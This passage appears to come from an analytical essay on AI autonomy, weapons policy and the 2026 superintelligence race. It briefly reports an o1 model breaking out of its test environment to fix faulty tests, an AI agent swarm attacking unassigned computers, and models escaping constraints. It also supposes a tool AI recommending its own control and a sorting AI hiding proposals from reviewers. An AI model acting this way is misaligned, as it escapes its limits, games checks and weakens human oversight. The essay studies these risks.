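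These are good reasons not to build a purely passive learner, but Scientist AI would also choose its experiments. If choosing tests well reduces the number needed to ten, it is still ten when a chemist carries them out. AlphaGo made all its practice moves inside a game. Gwern's "actions" even include a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine, which no critic of agents wants to stop. The argument therefore fails the test of *same meaning* when it is used to support letting AI act in the outside world.

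A narrower version of the objection still holds. AlphaGo learned by trial and reward, and that kind of training may give an AI goals even when it practices inside a computer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some faulty tests. Bengio and colleagues share this worry, so they want to train on fixed data. If trial and reward turn out to produce much better AI scientists, their design will produce fewer discoveries than promised. Nobody can measure the difference until someone builds a full version.

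### Who is waiting for the human?

People also slow things down. If a human step takes up a share *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed without removing them. In Yudkowsky's similar examples, a car can't wait for the driver's approval before correcting a skid, and a computer can't wait for approval before moving data around its memory.

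Medical research is different because human approval is seldom the slowest step. If a clinical trial lasts five years and a committee takes a month to approve it, removing the committee saves less than 2 percent of the time. The formula therefore supports autonomy much more strongly in trading and skid control, where narrow systems are enough, than in the search for cures.

The commercial incentive to let AI act alone is harder to answer. Gwern observes that drivers want to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Businesses likewise prefer finished work to advice on how to do it. The human may also become the main source of errors. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, human judgment at first added a great deal, but by around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's errors, even slips of the mouse.

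Saving labour is one of the *other reasons* that can justify a dangerous use after its first rationale has failed. A company that sells agents to save labour is not contradicting itself, and telling it that cures don't need agents will not change its mind. But it can't use the cures to excuse the risk. It has to argue that cheaper office work is worth the danger, and many people who would accept some danger for a cancer drug would not accept it for cheaper office work.

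Karnofsky had also heard the argument that people would build agents to gain power over their competitors. He replied that a programmer in such a hurry would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents. This was a fair answer to Yudkowsky's institute, but in giving it he conceded that inventing a safe tool would not be enough.

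### A short loop

Someone can turn a tool into an agent with very little work by asking it what to do next, having a program do it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would work on Scientist AI. If one instruction separates a tool from an agent, as in Karnofsky's own account, anyone who can edit the program can make the tool an agent by replacing that instruction.

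An AI used as a tool might recommend that its owner let it act alone. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan makes full use of the available resources, and the AI may be the best resource its owner has. If a company asks for the cheapest way to run its warehouses, an AI with no hidden motive may well recommend putting itself in charge of them, simply because that is the cheapest way.

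An agent built around Scientist AI would still have an advantage over today's agents, since its owner would have written its main goal in code that others could read. But Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans can bring back dangerous intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, because they help with almost any goal.

Tool AI therefore does badly on the test of the *holder*. A careful laboratory can keep its system as a tool, but its customers may turn it into an agent, and nobody can control a copy whose weights are public. Bengio and colleagues call for laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards. Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also impose strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three dangerous properties, with lighter rules for more limited systems. Enforcing such rules would be much harder than publishing a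 good design. But a good design would make the rules easier to adopt, because governments will find it easier to restrict agents if tools can supply most of what voters want.

### Approval without understanding

In a second form of the argument, AI would do most of the work, but a person would have to approve each action, as Wood proposed for robots about to shoot to kill. Developers say their systems can explain difficult subjects clearly. If so, the AI can explain each proposed action in a minute or two, and keeping a person in charge has almost no downside.

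Critics of this idea reply that approval becomes a formality when people can't judge what they are approving. Gwern reports signs that work pressure was turning American military drone operators into rubber stamps, and adds that people who rely on a machine lose the skill they would need to correct it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had made little progress in working out exactly what is gained by having a human approve an AI's suggestion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

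Even a conscientious reviewer can have too many proposals to check properly. Suppose an office AI makes 200 a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours, so the reviewer will skim. If only five would be hard to undo, a person can check those in under an hour and let the rest go through. This is close to the semi-autonomous system that Mitchell and colleagues prefer, and it still saves much of the labour. But someone has to sort the proposals correctly, and if an AI does the sorting, it may hide a proposal that a person should check.

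A clear explanation also helps the reviewer less than the argument supposes. The reviewer can see why the AI's plan would be a good one if the explanation is true, but a persuasive falsehood can be just as clear. To be worth having, approval must rest on a test that doesn't depend on the AI's claims, such as a laboratory trial. Bengio and colleagues would let users question any step of an explanation in more depth, but they expect some of the inference machine's answers to remain hard to interpret.

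### Which benefits need an agent?

Mathematics offers the best such test, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each spend 100 hours searching for a proof. Reviewing those 100,000 hours of work, at one minute per hour, would take a person about ten months full-time. People couldn't approve every step of the search, but they wouldn't need to, because a computer could check the finished proof.

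Difficult discoveries may also require an AI to write its own programs. Researchers needed 30 years and a computer cluster to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could beat such results only by doing original research and writing its own code. An AI that also ran the code would be at Mitchell and colleagues' highest level. But it could do all this inside a sealed computer, without any power over the outside world, since a proof is text.

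People can also share the work with AI. Yudkowsky mentioned theorem-proving programs in which a person suggests the route to a proof and the computer follows it. He considered such partnerships exceptions, found mainly where people can do something that AIs can't yet do.

Other benefits have needed even less autonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as a major scientific advance that required no agent. Translation and route-finding only require an AI to give an answer, and advice by its nature doesn't need an agent either. In the search for cures, an AI can propose a drug and people can run the trials.

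Relief from work is the benefit that clearly does need autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that organises a user's documents while the user spends time with family. An assistant that stopped for instructions every few minutes would save its user much less time, even if it had the same knowledge.

How much time an agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent attempts 100 three-hour tasks and completes 40, and a person must check all 100 and redo the failures. The successes save 120 hours. If each check takes half an hour, checking takes 50 hours, which leaves a net saving of 70 hours. If each check takes an hour and a half, the company loses 30 hours overall. A company in the second position will be tempted to stop checking, and skipping the checks will save it the most time on the work whose mistakes are hardest to find.

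## What happened when these arguments met weapons policy

A government can keep a policy even after critics expose an inconsistency in its reasons. Political scientists have tried to work out when such criticism does force a change. In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson describe rhetorical coercion, in which a speaker leaves an opponent with no reply that the public would accept, so the opponent gives way without having changed their mind. Their main example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men must serve in the army. Druze leaders demanded equal treatment in return for equal service, and politicians who had long tied citizenship to military service had no acceptable way to refuse.

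These arguments work only if the opponent needs an audience's approval and that audience would reject the replies the opponent would like to give. An official with one objection the audience considers respectable can avoid conceding.

Frank Schimmelfennig, another political scientist, developed the related idea of rhetorical entrapment, in which a state's past declarations trap it. During the Cold War, Western European governments often declared that their Community was open to the rest of Europe. These declarations committed them to little while communists ruled the east. After 1989 the new democracies asked to join, and many members feared losing subsidies and facing cheaper competitors. The applicants had almost no bargaining power, since trade with the members made up 40 to 65 percent of their trade but no more than 5 percent of the members'. But they kept quoting the Community's principles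 back to it, and reluctant governments could not openly refuse without casting doubt on their commitment to those principles. In 1993 the members agreed to let them in once they met certain conditions.

Schimmelfennig expects entrapment to work best in a close and lasting community with shared values, on questions central to the community's purpose. The norm also has to be clear, because otherwise a government can reinterpret it, say it doesn't apply, or appeal to a competing one. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, a set of five short essays with a reply from Schimmelfennig, finds strong support for the theory but calls for more care about its limits as the liberal international order weakens.

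### Sparing civilians in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that the members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023, the members told the group to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding what kind it would be (United Nations, 2025).

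The members decide everything by consensus. Even if each of the 128 had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only 28 percent of the time.

The United States has defended autonomous weapons in these talks largely on humanitarian grounds. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the existing law of war a robust framework for regulating all weapons. A year later, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

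- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- AI that helps commanders notice civilians and protected buildings
- better forecasts of the damage a strike will do
- automated targeting, which can make weapons more accurate
- robots and defensive systems that give soldiers under fire more time before they shoot back

The paper concluded that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to ban or stigmatise it. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) later described obtaining these benefits as one of the main challenges facing the talks.

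Most of the benefits don't require a weapon that chooses its own human targets. A shell can disarm itself, and software can warn of a nearby hospital, while a person decides what to attack. Many of the paper's examples of automated targeting are missiles that home in on a target a person has already chosen, or submunitions that look for tanks. Its example of a defensive autonomous weapon, the land-based Phalanx, shoots down incoming rockets and shells. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons aimed at people would still allow nearly all of this. The paper adds that the technology might create entirely new ways of protecting civilians, but it gives no examples, and the hope of unknown benefits is a weaker reason to reject a treaty than the benefits the paper describes.

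The United States also used an internal critique of its own. It has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but many of the countries that want rules on autonomous weapons have. The 2018 paper pointed out that this convention treats submunitions able to detect and engage a single target as a way to avoid indiscriminate harm. The argument is that countries that accepted this have already admitted that autonomy can make a weapon more humane. But that doesn't commit them to accepting autonomous weapons that target people, because the exception concerns a "target object" and the American example is a weapon against armoured vehicles.

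### The argument that states left out

The 2018 paper does not discuss robots that wound or capture enemies instead of killing them, but it comes close to Wood's argument from necessity. It recommends choosing weapons, aim points and angles of attack that reduce the danger to civilians without reducing the military advantage. Wood asks for the same care towards enemy soldiers. The paper also cites a rifle system that can hit within half an inch of its mark from half a mile away, which would be accurate enough to hit a stationary person in the knee.

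A 2024 US submission to the UN gives Wood's argument some further support. It repeats an earlier statement that designers of autonomous weapons can consider targeting issues in advance to an unusual degree, and that it may be appropriate to consider the legal implications of a weapon's programming. This weakens the reply that an aiming program is merely a way of using a lawful gun. But the United States was concerned with civilian casualties, and it could still argue, as Schmitt does, that enemy fighters are lawful targets.

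Press accounts of the talks' conclusion in November 2026 don't mention the argument from necessity or non-lethal design, and neither played a visible part in the dispute that divided the conference. Some delegation may still have raised them during the twelve years of meetings, or in the national views summarised in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

Campaigners relied mostly on external objections. The coalition Stop Killer Robots warns of "digital dehumanisation", Human Rights Watch has warned of gaps in accountability, and the ICRC wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The United States rejects that phrase, arguing in a 2024 submission that an operator can control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. The objection is fair, but it also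 makes it harder for the United States to reassure anyone by saying that a person approved a strike.

A better internal critique could have started from draft articles that the United States had proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These would forbid designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause excessive civilian harm in every engagement, or to carry out attacks for which no commander would be responsible. If the law already forbids all this, the United States should lose nothing by accepting a treaty that repeats it.

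The United States can reply that other countries would push for restrictions beyond the draft articles. It told the UN that new restrictions could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that kill more civilians. That is a reason to oppose a broad ban, but not a reason to refuse a binding treaty limited to the draft articles.

### What the votes changed

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and large majorities there have called for action. A resolution in December 2023 passed by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced a similar result in October 2026. These resolutions are easy to support because they don't oblige anyone to give up a weapon. In November the coalition counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

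The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations (2026). Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to this. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Members instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

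JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a significant step forward, but the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result an achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty.

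The conditions for entrapment were mostly missing. The convention's members include countries at war with each other, so they are hardly a close community. Everyone accepts the norm of protecting civilians, but it doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons protect or endanger them, and each side claimed that the norm supported its position. Opponents therefore had a publicly acceptable reply, and because they also had a veto, they didn't need to convince anyone.

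Over the twelve years, the wording changed from discussing the weapons to drafting elements of an instrument, and then to elaborating one. Public argument may have contributed to this change, but the change may also have suited the opponents, who could agree to each new stage without giving anything up.

### Two limits in a contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 concerned some of the same weapons, but the critic was now one of the department's suppliers. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the department was using its model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. He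 met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree.

Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the government can legally buy much of that data.

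The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Shortly before the deadline on the 27th, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. After the deadline, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts the use of its products in defence work.

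### Dangerous and essential

Officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

A supplier can be both essential and a risk. A town that gets all its water from one company has a great deal to fear if that company proves unreliable. The department made a similar argument in court, saying that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation.

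The two remedies conflict, since the government can't sensibly force a company to supply the military while telling the military to get rid of its products. But officials had presented them as alternatives and carried out only the second. Amodei's criticism was therefore strongest before the deadline, when it gave people a reason to doubt that officials believed the claims behind both threats. The six-month phase-out raises a similar doubt. A department that seriously feared sabotage would want to stop using Claude at once, though it might accept the danger for a while if it had no replacement ready.

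### A promise that should cost nothing

The other internal critique is that if the department has no interest in the two uses, as Parnell stated, it loses nothing by signing a contract that forbids them.

The department can reverse this argument and say that if it will never do these things, Anthropic loses nothing by removing the clauses. Anthropic answers that policies change and that some of the surveillance it fears may be legal, so a written limit protects against future decisions as well as present ones. That is a good reason to want the clauses, but it also concedes that they have a drawback for the department, since they might one day stop it from doing something it wants to do.

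The critique also has trouble with the test of *same meaning*. Parnell disclaimed weapons that operate without human involvement. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon and sends it into an area is involved, even if the machine then picks every target. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of weapons that remove people from that choice of targets. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that less human involvement may sometimes be more appropriate and that such situations will probably become more common. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the submission calls flexible. So the department could honestly disclaim weapons that operate without human involvement while wanting to keep the option of building weapons that pick their own targets.

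The department's agreement with OpenAI, announced within hours of the break with Anthropic, supports this reading. OpenAI said the agreement kept its models from directing autonomous weapons, but the published wording barred this only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department was willing to accept written limits as long as it could still change the policy they depended on.

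### What the courts said

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation made under one of the statutes. Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also said that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude.

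Lin took the department's stated need as given and pointed to a milder way to meet it. This is the kind of internal critique that shows a measure is unnecessary. If Amodei made such an argument, the department could reply that elected officials, not companies, run the military, and many people would accept that. That reply did not answer Lin, because a court can ask whether the reasons for a decision fit the powers that Congress granted.

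On 8 April 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the danger of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Both orders were provisional, and together they left Anthropic subject to one designation but not the other.

### The school at Minab

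The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

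Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). AI therefore clearly helped to run the campaign, but it is unclear whether it chose the school or missed signs of what the building was.

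If the officials are right that the intelligence was outdated, better aim would not have saved the children, because a more accurate missile is only more likely to hit the chosen target, even when that target is the wrong building. The strike bears more directly on another claimed benefit, that AI makes commanders more aware of civilians. The American paper of 2018 illustrated that claim with Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that the system used in Iran grew out of. A single disaster can't refute a claim about averages, since officers working without AI have also bombed schools and hospitals by mistake. Testing the claim would require comparing the rate of such mistakes with and without the system.

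Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that planners without AI prepare 100 targets a day and misidentify 2 percent of them. If AI lets them prepare 1,000 a day and cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent, they misidentify five a day instead of two. The American papers argue that greater accuracy lets an army fire fewer weapons for the same result. That holds if the number of targets stays the same, but a system that finds targets faster gives commanders a reason to add more.

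Neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor Anthropic's contract would clearly have prevented the strike, because a person was supposed to approve it. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single officer would have had 86 seconds per target. Fifty officers working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, which is enough time for a serious check, but only if they had more than the same outdated intelligence to check it against.

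## What happened when these arguments met the politics of the AI race

Critics called powerful weapons self-defeating long before anyone raced to build superintelligence. American leaders heard such arguments twice during the Cold War, rejecting them for the hydrogen bomb but eventually acting on them for missile defence.

### A bomb with no upper limit

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. In a report dated 30 October 1949, all eight members present advised against the programme.

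Engineers can make a hydrogen bomb almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel, as long as something can carry it. This appealed to supporters but was the committee's main objection. Six members wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that its unlimited power made its very existence "a danger to humanity as a whole".

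These objections are partly external, because they rest on a moral view about killing civilians that supporters could reject. But the six members also answered the military case on its own terms. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, America's many atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Fermi and Rabi suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought a test would probably be detectable even without inspectors.

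The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. Advocates of racing for superintelligence now say much the same about China. On 31 January 1950, President Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for about seven minutes. By later accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

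It is still unclear whether restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, a former head of an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely, because it could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. York better answers Truman's question, because he explains what the United States could have done if the Russians had gone ahead.

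### A shield that invites more missiles

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs wanted a system to protect American cities. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued against building a large one in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said the Soviets would respond by adding enough missiles to cancel it out, so the United States would spend about $40 billion and be no safer.

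Suppose an attacker has 1,000 warheads and a new shield stops half of them. The attacker can restore the original threat by building another 1,000. The defender has paid for a shield, but 1,000 warheads would still get through, or 2,000 if the shield fails.

McNamara accepted only part of what supporters of missile defence claimed. He said an impenetrable shield would be worth far more than $40 billion if one were possible. His argument therefore depended on the shield being good enough to alarm the Soviets but not good enough to stop the missiles they would add. He also weakened his case by announcing a smaller system, costing about $5 billion, to defend against China.

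The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected the argument when McNamara put it to him that June, because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. But negotiations began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a later protocol cut this to one site. The treaty did not stop the competition in offensive weapons, and both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

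Historians disagree about why the Soviets changed their minds. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists who had discussed the problem with American colleagues for years. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought the American programme had served as a bargaining chip, because the Soviets wanted to stop a system more advanced than theirs. If they were right, the threat of building defences did as much to bring about the treaty as the argument that building them was pointless.

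### Why the outcomes differed

The Soviet Union's conduct made restraint look riskier in 1949 than in 1972. In 1949 the Soviet Union had just ended the American nuclear monopoly, years earlier than many people expected, and had already rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. By 1972 it had spent more than two years negotiating over missile defence.

Limits on missile defences were also easier to verify. The defences needed huge radars that took years to build, and by then satellites could photograph them. In 1949 the Americans could detect a nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust from the air, but they could not detect the research that came before it.

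Missile defence was expensive, and many people near the proposed sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on a measure to stop the programme, and the vice president broke the tie. The government made its decision on the hydrogen bomb mostly in secret, so no comparable opposition could form.

The critics' official roles may have mattered too. Oppenheimer's committee could only advise, and its appeal to morality made it easy to treat its members as scientists speaking outside their expertise. McNamara ran the Pentagon and talked about missiles and money. At a meeting in January 1967, the president's current and former science advisers all agreed with him that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work.

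Nobody can tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. A superintelligence project resembles missile defence in needing large, visible buildings, but the fear of coming second resembles the fear of 1949. The project's cost is also less of an obstacle, because private companies expect to profit from their investment. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money. Investors in Stargate, a private American programme of AI data centres, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion.

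### The call for a Manhattan Project

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how American policymakers' general concern about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it. In October 2022 the United States responded with sweeping export controls meant to slow China down.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission did not say in the recommendation how China might react to such a programme.

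Katzke and Futerman were directly answering proposals like this, and AI Frontiers published a shortened version of their argument in April 2025 for readers interested in national security. It kept the three dangers (war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home) and added an appeal to President Trump. It said his style of foreign policy might suit him to negotiate a way out, and that he should begin by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, "at home and abroad".

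The self-defeat argument had thus reached the debate in Washington in a form that people worried about China could accept, but there is no sign that it changed policy. The United States has left building AGI mainly to private companies. The critics would have expected the same from an administration that favours private enterprise, even if it had never heard of them.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan, *Winning the race*, which aims to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers". They observe that the administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

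On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he did not want to give up America's edge over China, and that he said winning would help to deal with the risks. That claim reverses the self-defeat argument, whose supporters think the effort to win is what makes the risks so large.

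Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" on superintelligence and said that China took the same position. Two days later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not cooperating: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

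An internal critic could cite Trump's claim that the United States is leading "by a lot", since Aschenbrenner's plan was to use part of such a lead to work on safety. The president could reply that the lead is large only because nobody has slowed down, or that China would use the delay to steal what it needs. The first reply does not help him much, because if a short delay would erase the lead, the United States is not leading "by a lot". The risk of theft is a reason for better security whether or not the companies slow down.

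On 29 September the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president still opposed working with China on AI safety.

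Trump's tone softened in November, but his reasons stayed much the same. Early in the month he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). He did not discuss in any of these statements what China might do if it expected to lose, which is central to Katzke and Futerman's case.

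The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might reduce the danger of war by keeping either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Governments have set up hotlines for other dangers without concluding that a race was self-defeating, so this one is not evidence that the argument had persuaded anyone.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

The essay the reporter had asked about, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), used only part of the self-defeat argument. It gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

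He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that they then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and said the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

This is a real change from his 2024 essay, in which he wanted democracies to scale up quickly. But he has kept the premise behind the race. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company, Anthropic, takes the same view in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and that their task is largely to avoid squandering their advantage.

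The day after the September essay appeared, Bauschard (2026) used the rest of the self-defeat argument against it in *The Race to What?* Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. These questions raise Katzke and Futerman's first two dangers, and Amodei had already admitted that control was in doubt.

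Amodei can answer the question about control by saying that he wants to slow down because control is uncertain. The question about China is harder for him, because a slower American project that stays ahead still ends with an American advantage, and China would have more time to anticipate it.

Outsiders also attacked the essay. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about commercial pressure but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's point is a good reason to have someone outside the industry enforce the limits, but not a reason to reject them.

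### A ban and a warning from Beijing

The best-known call to stop came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

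The demand is based on safety and public consent, and it includes no argument that a country which wants to win should refuse to race. Critics answered with the racing argument. Roussel and colleagues quote a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, saying that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The reply cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had recently announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments.

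That is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but it only applies to a proposal for everybody to stop if China would refuse or cheat. The *Statement* did not say how a ban would bind China, and Roussel and colleagues wrote their model of the race partly to fill this gap. Neither government has adopted the ban.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (LessWrong, *Trump on superintelligence*, November 2026).

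The warning matters to the self-defeat argument because two countries can trust each other to hold back only if each knows that the other sees the danger. Americans now have some public evidence that influential people in China do. But a journal essay does not commit the Chinese government to any limit, and a government that secretly wanted to overtake the United States might publish the same essay to slow the Americans down. Fear of losing control is also only one of the argument's premises, so a reader could share that fear and still conclude that China should build a safer superintelligence first.

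### Limits proposed by the builders

The clearest use of a self-defeat argument in 2026 came from OpenAI, which is trying to build superintelligence. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and published on 30 November, says that AI should increase people's power over their own lives and keep them in control of the future. Altman and Brockman give this aim as their reason both for building AI and for limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people. On this reasoning, an AI that ended human control would defeat the purpose of building it.

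*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that, even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This sounds contradictory if "aligned" means that the AI does what its operator tells it to do. It makes more sense as a point about oversight, because people who cannot understand what a system is doing have to trust that it is obeying them.

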